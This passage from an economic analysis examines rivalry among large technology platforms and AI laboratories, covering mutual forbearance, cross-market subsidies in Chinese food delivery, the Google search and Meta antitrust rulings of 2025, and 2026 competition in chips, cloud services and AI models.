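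Linking markets can then make price wars worse. Thomas gives an example in which each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a slump, and a slump sets off a price war. If the companies treat the markets separately, the chance of a war in both is 1 in 16, and the chance of a war in exactly one is 6 in 16. If a slump in either market sets off a war in both, the chance of a war in both rises to 7 in 16. The chance of peace in both is 9 in 16 either way, so the link only turns wars in one market into wars in both.

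Thomas admits these strategies are too crude, and the rest of his paper looks for the best ones available. Even with the best strategies, a market where companies see everything may not help them in a market where they don't. Linking the markets helps only if both have enough noise, because the companies use the link by punishing bad results that occur in both markets at once, which rarely happens when there is little noise.

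An AI company's cut to a model's list price is public within minutes, but a discount in a private cloud contract or a decision to train a much larger model may stay secret for months.

### When links between markets sharpen rivalry

Forbearance depends on a company being able to retaliate when a rival attacks. In 2011 Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne described platform envelopment, a strategy that often leaves the attacked company unable to retaliate. A company with many users in one market enters another by adding the second market's product to what its users already have. If a maker of office software adds a video-meeting tool at no extra charge, its customers don't need to sign a new contract. A company that sells only video meetings can't respond by giving away office software. Edwards's point about small companies applies here too, although the specialist may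 be the leader in its own market.

A related mechanism is cross-market subsidy, in which a company accepts thin profits or losses on one product because its users bring in money elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, models it with Chinese food delivery in mind. In the model, one company only delivers food, while its competitor also earns money from each user through other services, such as loans or advertising. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an order costs either company 20 yuan to deliver and brings the second company another 6 yuan elsewhere. The second company can charge 15 yuan and still make 1 yuan per order, while the first loses 5 yuan per order if it matches that price.

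The first company has to match it anyway, because if its share falls too far the restaurants leave and the service collapses. Chen concludes that once an extra user is worth enough in other markets, both companies will sell below cost permanently, whereas in predatory pricing a company usually takes losses only until it has driven out its competitor and then raises prices.

Meituan has 67 per cent of Chinese food delivery, and it and Alibaba's Ele.me together have about 95 per cent. Those shares alone put the concentration index above 5,200. Yet Chen reports that the market leaders earn margins of only 10 to 15 per cent on delivery. In February 2025 the online retailer JD.com entered with prices 30 to 50 per cent below theirs, and Meituan responded with larger subsidies of its own. Chen puts the industry's losses at over 100 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, and says none of the three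 companies had eased off six months after JD.com entered.

The evidence fits the model less well than Chen suggests. The model predicts losses on delivery, but Meituan made 20.3 billion yuan from delivery in 2024, on revenue of 156.2 billion. Meituan also differs from the model's delivery-only company because it sells hotel bookings and other services, at a 36 per cent margin. Chen writes that Chinese platforms earn lower margins than American ones, but the paper's table lists an operating margin of 1 to 3 per cent for the leading American delivery company. Six months of subsidies could also turn out to be an ordinary price war. Chen calls the evidence suggestive, which seems fair for the JD.com episode but too strong for the claim about permanent losses.

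The episode does show how little protection two dominant companies have against an outsider with money and customers from another business.

Cross-market benefits can also end restraint between companies that already meet in several markets. In the two-market example, holding back was worth 2.5 and attacking was worth 2. Suppose a surprise attack also wins customers who keep using the attacker's other services after the price war begins, and those customers are worth 0.6. Attacking is now worth 2.6, so the companies fight.

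### What favours restraint

Companies are most likely to hold back when each has a secure home market, when they can see each other's moves, and when few outsiders can take the business they leave alone. A secure home market matters because the threat of losing it deters a company from attacking elsewhere. If there is a one-in-three chance each period that new technology will wipe out both home markets, the weight on the future falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and holding back in the two-market example is worth 1.67, compared with 2 for attacking. A platform that thinks AI may ruin its core business therefore has less reason to hold back, even if AI has not yet taken any of its customers.

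AI could make the platforms compete harder without bringing them into many more of the same markets, by making the future of their core businesses less certain. If it did bring them into more of the same markets, rivalry might not increase much, provided their positions there became settled and they had few serious competitors.

The threat of retaliation in other markets could in principle support a safety agreement as well. Suppose two developers agree to hold back their models until certain safeguards are ready, and either would gain 3 by breaking the agreement. If the other can respond only by releasing its own model, the developer that broke the agreement loses 2 and still comes out ahead, so the agreement fails. If the other can also end a cloud or distribution contract worth 1.5 to that developer, the total loss is 3.5 and both of them wait. A theoretical model of an AI race that assumes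 the developers meet in no other market would leave out this second penalty.

Such a penalty would work only if the developers could detect a breach. Ending the contract would also cost the company imposing the penalty some revenue, so the threat might not be believable. A laboratory that rents its computing power from a platform has a lot to lose and little to threaten in return, so the agreement would bind the laboratory more tightly than the platform. Two companies that can punish each other for releasing a model early can also use the same threat to discourage price cuts.

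## How generative AI gave the platforms a common product, and what two courts made of it, 2022 to 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several platforms had reason to worry that the same kind of product would hurt their core businesses. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers requests with text it generates. It runs on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It is a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, whereas older AI mostly sorted, ranked or recommended existing items.

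### One model, many businesses

Developers build a generative AI model in two stages, as Judge Amit Mehta explained in his remedies opinion in the search case, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). In pre-training, which is slow and expensive, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, mostly public web pages. In post-training, developers give it examples of particular kinds of work, such as writing code or answering questions. One pre-trained model can learn many kinds of work this way.

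This makes it cheaper to enter a second market. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that pre-training costs $1bn and adapting the model to one product costs $50m. A search company that trained a model only to enter office software would need to earn $1.05bn there to break even. If it had already trained the model to protect its search business, it would need to earn only $50m. A market that was too small or too well defended to enter may now be worth trying. Langlois's point about a shared skill applies even more strongly here, because a general-purpose model lets companies reuse most of the product as well as the skill.

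By spring 2025, generative AI was in every significant Google product, a Google witness testified. Microsoft had added it to its Bing search engine and Edge browser and offered a separate assistant called Copilot. Meta had added it to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

A model alone can't serve as a search engine, though, because its knowledge stops at the date of its training data and it sometimes makes up facts. Developers reduce both problems by "grounding" the model, which means that software looks up the user's question in a search index and the model writes its answer from the results. Few companies have a good index. Google supplied search results to Meta for grounding but turned down a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI was unhappy with the quality of its other suppliers and started building its own index. So a general-purpose model lowers the cost of entering search, but companies that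 already have an index keep a large advantage.

The platforms also need the same inputs. A data centre full of AI chips can train a model for shopping as easily as one for search, and a researcher who can improve one can usually improve the other. If Meta and Microsoft both order scarce chips, each may raise the price or lengthen the wait for the other, even if they have no customers in common. This competition for supplies doesn't show that customers would switch between their products.

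### Assistants that come between a platform and its customers

Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that the company wanted ChatGPT to become a "super assistant" that could help with any task. If a user asked for shoes, for example, it would find options and complete the purchase. That user would see no search adverts, and might never open a retailer's website or look for its app in an app store. Google, Amazon and Apple earn money in different ways, but all three could lose some of it to such an assistant.

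How much revenue a search engine loses to a chatbot depends on which searches it loses. Suppose it handles 100 searches, of which 80 are factual questions that earn nothing and 20 are shopping searches that earn $1 each. If users take 40 of the factual questions to a chatbot, the search engine loses 40 per cent of its searches and none of its revenue. If they take 10 of the shopping searches, it loses 10 per cent of its searches and half its revenue.

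In spring 2025 chatbots were mostly taking searches that earned search engines little money. Witnesses told Mehta that people didn't yet use chatbots much for shopping, though developers were working to change that. Losing unprofitable searches still hurts search engines, because they use what people type and click to improve their results.

Google had this conflict inside its own business. Its Gemini chatbot app carried no adverts. Sissie Hsiao, a Google executive, testified that if people had to search after using Gemini, the product had failed. But Google also wanted Gemini to send shopping questions to its search engine, where it could sell adverts beside the results. The app sent hardly any traffic there. Improving Gemini could therefore reduce Google's search revenue, but if Gemini was worse, users could leave for ChatGPT and Google would lose that revenue anyway.

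### Bing and Bard, February 2023

Microsoft gave up trying to beat Google at search in 2014, but it tried again in February 2023 with a new version of Bing that combined its search engine with a large language model from OpenAI. Microsoft had invested over $13bn in OpenAI by the time of the search trial later that year. Google could retaliate in office software and the cloud, where it already competed with Microsoft, but it had far more to lose in search than Microsoft did.

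Google released a chatbot called Bard the same month, and later turned it into the Gemini app. Google also had a project called Magi to put generative AI into search. This became AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing above its search results in 2024. Google then added AI Mode, which people use for longer questions.

Changing a core product because of a competitor is good evidence of rivalry, but it is less clear which competitor Google was reacting to. ChatGPT came out before the new Bing and was growing very quickly, so Google might well have released Bard even if Microsoft had done nothing.

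Microsoft believed that AI had closed the quality gap between Bing and Google, at least on desktop computers. But no phone maker, mobile carrier or browser developer switched its default to Bing, and as far as Mehta knew, Bing's improvements had won it no market share. Neeva, a start-up with an AI-based search engine, couldn't get enough distribution and left the market.

OpenAI gained far more than Microsoft did. It estimated its own share of the American chatbot market at about 85 per cent in December 2024, with Gemini at 7 per cent, Anthropic's Claude at 3 per cent, and Copilot and a start-up called Perplexity sharing the rest. Google made its own estimate of daily queries in March 2025:

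| Chatbot | Queries a day, millions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,200 |
| Meta AI | over 200 |
| Gemini | 140 |
| Grok (xAI) | 75 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Perplexity | 30 |

On these figures, ChatGPT had about 71 per cent of the queries. Without Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek, which OpenAI's estimate didn't list, ChatGPT's share rises to 88 per cent, so the two estimates may differ largely because of which products each company counted. In both estimates, OpenAI, a laboratory, is well ahead of every platform.

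### A threat, but no lost share

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. No witness at the trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 made that threat a central issue. By then, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to look up with a search engine. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought chatbots were the likely reason.

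Still, Mehta wrote, "No existing rival has wrested market share from Google." Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent since it introduced AI Overviews, and he thought the feature might have strengthened its position. Safari's decline doesn't contradict the overall rise, because Safari is only one of the ways people reach Google.

Google's steady market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mehta had defined the market as general search engines, which excludes chatbots. If a million people switched from search engines to ChatGPT, the market would shrink, but Google's share might not change. The number of searches is a better guide, and it was still growing. So Mehta had found a threat and enormous investment, but no large loss of searches.

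### Why AI companies became "qualified competitors"

The government wanted Google to share data with "qualified competitors". The government's draft defined a competitor as a company that offered, or might offer, a general search engine or the text adverts that appear beside search results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity arguably didn't fit, because chatbots have many uses besides search. Mehta added makers of generative AI products to the definition. He also changed the requirement that applicants have a plan to compete "in" the search markets to "in or with" those markets. Applicants must also meet data security standards and pose no risk to national security.

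Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta relied on the remedies in the antitrust case against Microsoft, where the judge had included products that played no part in the finding against the company. That judge asked whether the newer products could work similarly to the older ones and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's monopoly. Mehta thought chatbots met this test because they answer the same broad range of questions as a search engine. He contrasted them with technology from a company called Branch, which he had refused to treat as a potential rival to Google because even Branch's chief executive said it didn't overlap with web search.

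This standard is much easier to meet than the usual test of a relevant market, because a company can be a qualified competitor before it has taken any searches from Google.

Qualified competitors get some of Google's search index and some of its data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. They can also buy Google's search results and text adverts, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own. OpenAI, which Google had turned down as a partner, could now apply for both arrangements.

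Mehta also wanted to stop Google from doing with chatbots what it had done with search. In January 2025 Google began paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones and make it the assistant that opens when the user holds down the side button. Under his ruling, Google may still make such payments, but it may not forbid phone makers from offering other chatbots or require them to keep Gemini for more than a year in return for a share of revenue.

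### Why Google kept Chrome

Google's browser, Chrome, has Google as its default search engine, and that default accounts for about 20 per cent of American searches. The government wanted Google to sell the browser. It may seem natural that the rise of AI saved Chrome, but AI wasn't among the reasons Mehta gave for refusing:

- Courts normally order a sale in such cases only if milder remedies are likely to fail, and the government hadn't shown that they would.
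- Google owed its position partly to a better product and sensible decisions, so the link between its illegal conduct and its dominance was too weak to justify a break-up.
- The illegal contracts didn't involve Google's ownership of Chrome, and over 80 per cent of Chrome's users were outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market.
- Chrome depended on Google for security, data storage, updates and much else, so a sale would probably have made it worse.

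The likely benefit wasn't huge either. Tasneem Chipty, the government's economist, estimated that selling Chrome would shift 7 per cent of the market from Google to its competitors.

### Possible competition and actual competition

AI influenced Mehta's decision on whether to ban Google from paying for default placement. He thought the case for a ban was sound. Cue hadn't disputed that Google's payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine, and Chipty predicted that a ban could move up to 31 per cent of queries to competitors, though Mehta found that estimate too speculative.

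He worried most about the harm to the companies that received the money. Many would probably keep Google as the default anyway because it was the best search engine, so Google would save billions and they would get nothing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the payments could put it out of business. Phone makers said they might raise prices or cut features.

Mehta added that allowing the payments was "more palatable" than it would have been at the end of the first trial. Investors had once avoided search, but hundreds of billions of dollars were now going into generative AI, and he thought its developers were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This gave him "hope" that Google wouldn't simply outbid them if they made better products.

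Mehta rejected Google's claim that AI had already made search more competitive, pointing to Bing's failure to gain share. Critics could still say that he treated possible competition as if it were actual, and MLex, a news service that covers regulation, headed part of its discussion of the ruling "Banking on AI displacing search". His rejection of Google's claim makes that criticism partly unfair. To justify leaving the payments alone, he needed only to believe that Google's competitors had a better chance than before.

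But whether they get that chance depends partly on the payments. A phone maker that earns a lot from Google's search default has a reason to turn down a chatbot company that wants the same place. Chipty had warned that continued payments would preserve the status quo even if Google could no longer demand exclusivity. Mehta accepted that allowing them might make his other remedies less effective, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't substantially recover. MLex pointed out that this could mean many years without effective enforcement, and the market may have changed completely by then. On search alone, the argument for a ban seems stronger. But Mehta was also weighing the possibility that chatbots would displace search anyway, in which case a ban would have hurt Mozilla and the phone makers for little benefit.

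On 5 December 2025 Mehta issued another opinion, also titled *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), on drafting the final judgment. Under the terms he had set in September, the judgment lasts six years and takes effect 60 days after the court enters it, but a technical committee to help enforce it starts work at once.

### Social media: a market that had already changed

In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Mehta also sits, rejected the case on 18 November 2025 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025).

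The FTC argued that Meta's market was "personal social networking", which contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Boasberg held that the market also included at least TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta had no monopoly in it. Including TikTok alone would have defeated the FTC's case, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Steptoe's *musings on meta*. Boasberg allowed that the FTC's market might have existed when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp, or even when the FTC sued in 2020, but he read the law as requiring the FTC to prove a current violation.

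Meta's apps are free, so Boasberg could not directly apply the usual test of a market, which considers the effect of a price increase. He instead considered a rise in the "quality-adjusted price", as A&O Shearman's *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit* explains. More adverts or worse features would count as a price increase.

John List, an economist who testified for Meta, ran an experiment that made the apps more expensive to use. He tracked the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, so each hour they kept scrolling cost them $4. A control group received a fixed weekly sum. The paid group cut their use of the app by about two-thirds.

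When people spent less time on Facebook or Instagram, more of the freed time went to YouTube than to any other app. That could simply mean that YouTube is popular, so List also divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time. An app that had 10 per cent of someone's phone time and received 10 per cent of the freed time would have a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 suggests that people were using the app as a replacement.

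| App people turned to | Ratio when they cut Facebook | Ratio when they cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Facebook | | 2.4 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app stood out. Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, so time that moves between them isn't lost to a competitor. But YouTube belongs to Alphabet, so the experiment is good evidence that Meta and Alphabet take users' time from each other. It doesn't show whether advertisers would move their money as readily.

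### Outages and bans

Boasberg thought List's experiment was the best single piece of evidence, but he also had several episodes in which an app had suddenly disappeared.

When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok.

India banned TikTok in 2020. List estimated what would have happened without the ban by combining data from several other countries, weighted so that their earlier usage matched India's. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, compared with no change in the combined group. Their time on Instagram was up 150 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in the combined group.

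TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025. During the outage, Americans used Instagram 58 or 72 per cent more than at the same time on earlier weekends, depending on the measure, and Facebook 10 or 12 per cent more. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. More of the time people would have spent on TikTok went to Facebook and Instagram than to YouTube, where users should have gone first if TikTok had been mainly a source of video entertainment, as the FTC said.

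A short outage is weak evidence of how users would respond to a price increase, because it forces them to leave and they know the app will soon be back. The Indian evidence is better on this point because the effect kept growing for months. Boasberg admitted that none of the evidence directly measured whether a small price increase would drive away enough users to be unprofitable.

The FTC also raised a problem that lawyers call the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about whether cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. A monopolist raises its price until customers start leaving for inferior products. Any further increase then drives many customers away, which makes the monopolist appear to have close competitors. By this argument, if Meta was already showing more adverts than it could have under competition, List's payments would have made TikTok and YouTube look like closer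 substitutes than they were. The objection is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with TikTok's arrival in the United States in 2018, after which young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter and Meta expected to lose $3bn in advertising revenue.

Like Mehta's, Boasberg's ruling is a trial judge's decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

### Which kind of AI made the apps alike

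Meta copied TikTok by adding Reels, short videos chosen by an algorithm, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube added a similar feature, Shorts, while TikTok added ways to find and message friends. Boasberg found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had come to have "nearly identical main features". By January 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time, and 7 per cent of their Instagram time, looking at friends' posts.

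He gave six causes:

1. Most Americans got smartphones, which made it easy to keep up with friends in group chats.
2. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere.
3. AI became much better at picking, from millions of posts, the one that a particular user would enjoy.
4. People's lists of Facebook friends grew out of date, so friends' posts became less interesting.
5. TikTok showed that an app could succeed with recommended videos, and Meta had to respond.
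6. People became less willing to post in public, which left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show.

Generative AI is not among the six causes. The relevant AI was the recommendation system, which chose among videos people had already made, and Meta had added Reels to both apps before ChatGPT existed. Four of the causes don't involve AI, and TikTok's recommendation system would have been of little use to it if phones couldn't play video smoothly. The Meta case therefore supports the claim that AI has increased rivalry between platforms only if "AI" includes recommendation systems, and even then AI is one cause among several.

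An experiment like List's could provide similar evidence about generative AI, by paying people to use Google less and recording how much of the freed time they spent on ChatGPT, Bing or Meta AI. Mehta's findings about chatbots and search rested mostly on executives' testimony and the companies' own query counts.

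## Where the platforms compete in 2026, and how hard

The consultancy Bain (2025) argued that the leaders of the cloud era had competed mostly in applications, and that AI would bring fierce competition in infrastructure, models and devices as well.

The table below shows which businesses the main companies were in by December 2026. "Core" means a business that made the company large, "established" means one it was already in when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and "new" means one it has entered since. "Own use" means the company makes the product mainly for itself.

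| | Chips | Cloud | Models | Assistants | Advertising | Shopping | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Established | Established | New | Established | Core | Established | Established |
| Amazon | Established | Core | New | Established | Established | Core | Established |
| Apple | Own use | – | Own use | Established | Established | – | Core |
| Meta | Own use | – | New | New | Core | Established | Established |
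| Microsoft | Own use | Core | New | Established | Established | – | Established |
| Nvidia | Core | – | New | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Own use | New | Core | Core | New | New | Planned |

The marks are judgements, and a dash means little or no activity. Shopping includes marketplaces and price comparison. The table has no column for office software, Microsoft's other core business.

Five of the six new entries by platforms are in models, and the sixth is Meta's assistant. The platforms were mostly already in the markets in the other columns, so AI has changed what they sell there more than which markets they are in. OpenAI has expanded into new markets more than the platforms have.

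Some of the new entries are further along than others. Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026, for uses such as coding, images and transcription, while keeping its partnership with OpenAI. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93bn, but Shivam reports that the deal should not close until the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it. OpenAI announced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and a test of adverts in January 2026. Half a year before that test, *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025), in the technology newsletter Stratechery, still asked whether OpenAI would ever find a way to add advertising to its subscriptions.

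### What the companies live on

In 2020, online advertising brought in 80 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, by The Economist's count. In the quarter that ended in September 2026 it brought in about 64 per cent, or $82bn of $127.6bn. (Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) puts advertising at $96.3bn, but that includes $14.3bn from subscriptions, platforms and devices.) Amazon got a tenth of its revenue from the cloud in 2020 and gets 23 per cent from it now.

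Most of the recent change comes from cloud services. The next table combines the company totals from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) with the year-earlier cloud figures from Mark Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). For Microsoft, the table includes only Azure, its main cloud service.

| | Cloud's share of revenue, Q3 2025 | Cloud's share of revenue, Q3 2026 | Cloud's share of the year's revenue growth |
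|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 15% | 24% | 62% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | about 60% |
| Microsoft | 29% | 36% | about 73% |

All three companies now get most of their growth from a market in which they compete with each other, though most of their revenue still comes from outside it.

Together, they got 26 per cent of their revenue from the cloud, up from just under 20 per cent a year earlier. The Economist's measure of overlap rose from a fifth to two-fifths between 2015 and 2020, or about four percentage points a year. The cloud alone has recently been adding more than six. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because The Economist's total also included Apple and Facebook, and including them would make the recent rise smaller. Still, we would expect this sort of acceleration if AI were making the platforms compete more directly, and there is fairly good reason to credit AI with it. Synergy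 Research Group, a market research company, says that AI-specific services now make up about a third of the cloud market, whose growth rate has risen for 12 quarters in a row.

The three companies increasingly overlap in a market they already shared before ChatGPT. Apple and Meta aren't on Synergy's list of significant cloud providers. Meta's Muse assistant is free while the company considers its options, so for now it adds costs but no subscription revenue.

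### Chips: what a sold-out market can hide

Google has been developing its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since 2013. For a long time, customers could use them only by renting them in Google's own data centres. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026), the company opened them to other data centres in the second quarter of 2026, and in October it announced that Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, would offer them too. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports that Google also sells the chips directly to customers for their own buildings and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

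By November Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms and retailers. A month earlier it had released free software that lets programs written in PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, run on TPUs without being rewritten (both from Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*). The software may matter more than the customer count, because having to rewrite programs helps keep customers with their existing chip supplier.

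Alphabet told investors that chip sales made a "meaningful" contribution to its cloud revenue but published no figure, according to Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*, so outsiders can only estimate the size of the business. For 2027, TD Cowen forecasts sales of $62.5bn, Morgan Stanley $84bn and Wells Fargo $99bn. These forecasts may not be comparable, because some could include rented chips.

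Even a reliable sales figure wouldn't show how many customers Nvidia had lost. In an invented example, customers want 100 chips and Nvidia can make only 70. If Google then sells 20, it has 22 per cent of the market, but Nvidia still sells all 70, probably at the same price. If Nvidia could make 100, each chip Google sold might well mean one fewer sale for Nvidia.

The market in 2026 looks more like the first case. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in October that capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, was sold out for the next year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were using the capacity almost as fast as it arrived (IT Masters Mag, *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*, 2026). Chris Ballard, whose investment firm owns Alphabet shares, thinks Google will probably take market share from Nvidia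 eventually.

Chips that a company makes for its own use may worry Nvidia as much. Microsoft's Maia 200 was in production by October 2026 and running its Copilot assistant, and Microsoft plans to deploy the Maia family on a far larger scale from 2027. Maia can affect Nvidia even if Microsoft never sells it, because each chip Microsoft installs may be one fewer it has to buy from Nvidia. Having its own chips also improves Microsoft's bargaining position, much as Corwin Edwards described in 1955.

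Selling TPU systems uses up Google's cash because it has to build them before customers pay. Analysts disagree about how profitable the chips are. Morgan Stanley assumes a gross margin of 30 per cent, while an investor at Ballard's firm told Reuters that he saw no reason for margins to be much different from Nvidia's, which he called "incredible". If chip supply catches up with demand, margins that high would give Google and Nvidia plenty of room to cut prices, and it would soon be clear whether they were close rivals.

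### Cloud: shares moved, margins rose

Haranas gives Synergy's estimates of the cloud infrastructure market, which was worth $168bn in the third quarter of 2026:

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |

Amazon appears to have lost three points of market share to Google, but it could have done so without losing a customer, because the market grew by 55 per cent in a year while Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent. Three points are worth about $5bn a quarter, which could include both business that Google won in competition with Amazon and business that Amazon lacked the capacity to serve. Google Cloud's 103 per cent growth is even less useful for comparing the two companies, because Google now includes chip sales to other data centres in that figure.

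Operating margins at Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses rose over the year, whereas a price war usually lowers margins. *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's margin rose from 23.7 to 36.2 per cent and that Amazon's cloud earned 38.7 per cent. Amazon's cloud operating profit grew by about 56 per cent, faster than its revenue, which implies a margin of about 34.5 per cent a year earlier.

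A shortage of computing power is a simpler explanation for these margins than mutual forbearance, although forbearance would also produce them and the three leading providers do meet in many other markets. A company with more customers than computing power has nothing to gain by cutting its prices, so it doesn't need to trust its competitors to hold back.

Restraint has also become harder in one respect, because new companies are entering the market. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, now has 3 per cent of the market. Anthropic has 2 per cent, as does CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. The top five providers hold 69 per cent. In 2020 the top five held almost 80 per cent of public cloud services, a narrower market than the one in the table, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Nudges Up as Amazon and Microsoft Solidify Leadership*.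 John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or disappear. If that happens and supply catches up with demand, the three large providers would find restraint easier.

### Spending on data centres

Alphabet said in July that it might spend up to $205bn on buildings and equipment in 2026, and Garman put Amazon's figure near $220bn. A monopolist would also build data centres if its customers wanted far more computing power, so sums like these don't prove that there is an arms race, though people often cite them as proof.

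Signed orders explain a lot of Alphabet's spending. Google Cloud had contracts worth $560.8bn at the end of September and expected to turn more than 55 per cent of that into revenue within two years. That averages at least $154bn a year, compared with current annualised revenue of about $123bn, so Google Cloud has to expand just to deliver what it has already sold.

Rivalry may help to explain why Alphabet is spending so fast. It spent $9.1bn more cash than it took in during the quarter, its second such quarter in a row, while borrowing $28.7bn and selling $12.4bn of shares. Its share price fell by about 11 per cent after it reported these results. It could have spent less and let customers wait, but some of them would presumably have gone to Amazon or Microsoft. The spending figures can't show how much of the spending is due to fear of losing those customers.

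Meta's recruitment drive in 2025 is better evidence of rivalry than a large budget is, because Meta was reacting to being behind. Its Llama 4 model had disappointed people that spring, and its next flagship was late. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then contacted hundreds of researchers and engineers himself and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Stratechery had thought AI mostly helped Meta's core business, but took the campaign's apparent desperation as a sign that the business was in more danger than Stratechery had realised. However, the companies ahead of Meta included laboratories such as OpenAI as well as platforms.

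### Models: a new leader every seven weeks

The research institute Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into a single capabilities index. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

That shows intense rivalry in development, or at least that no developer could stop the others from catching up. It doesn't show that customers moved 17 times. Suppose (with invented numbers) that developers A and B keep overtaking each other, and that each time one takes the lead, 2 per cent of the other's customers switch to it. If A starts with 80 per cent of the customers and B takes the lead first, A still has about 70 per cent after 17 changes of lead.

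Several things might explain why so few customers switch. The new leading model may be only slightly better, and on work that a particular business doesn't do. A company may have spent months connecting a model to its software and getting its security staff to approve it. Stratechery argues that businesses would rather use AI near the data they already store with a cloud provider than move the data. And many people use whatever AI comes with their phone or office software. OpenAI estimated that it held most of the American chatbot market in December 2024, during a period when no model kept the technical lead for long.

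Customers can also switch between models without the change showing up in market shares. Google's new agent for office work, which Asianet Newsable reports was in private preview in October, picks a model for each task and uses both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Someone using it could move from Gemini to Claude and back within an afternoon while remaining Google's customer.

Prices are a better guide to how hard companies compete if they change in response to a competitor. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a customer sends to Ergo and $3 per million that Ergo writes. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Ergo cost $1.41 a task on Amazon's own coding tests, compared with $1.58 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi did better on the DeepSWE programming test, scoring 77.9 to Ergo's 74.2. The 11 per cent saving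 makes Ergo a real alternative for routine work, but it is not an obvious reason to switch to a somewhat weaker model. By early December, Ergo had been available for only a few days, so it was too soon to tell whether Moonshot or anyone else would cut prices in response.

Amazon's executives made statements about Ergo that support both sides of the argument. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chips division, said the company had noticed that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model, and had decided to offer one. That sounds like Petit's account of companies looking for customers whom nobody is serving. But Peter DeSantis admitted that Amazon had gone quiet on new models because it needed to retool to keep up with the pace customers expected (Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) quotes both men). If Amazon had to retool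 because other companies were releasing models faster, it was responding to rivals.

Amazon also doesn't need to make money on the model itself, because it earns money when customers run Ergo on Amazon's cloud and chips. A laboratory that depends on selling access to its models can't easily match that arrangement. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) announced the model alongside Trainium3SR, a new chip designed to make models like Ergo respond faster.

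### Comparing the laboratories' revenue

Comparing OpenAI's published revenue with Anthropic's doesn't show whether customers are switching. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50bn, though many reports two months earlier had put it at about $68bn. Part of the gap came from accounting, since Anthropic counts revenue from cloud partners such as Amazon and Google and OpenAI doesn't.

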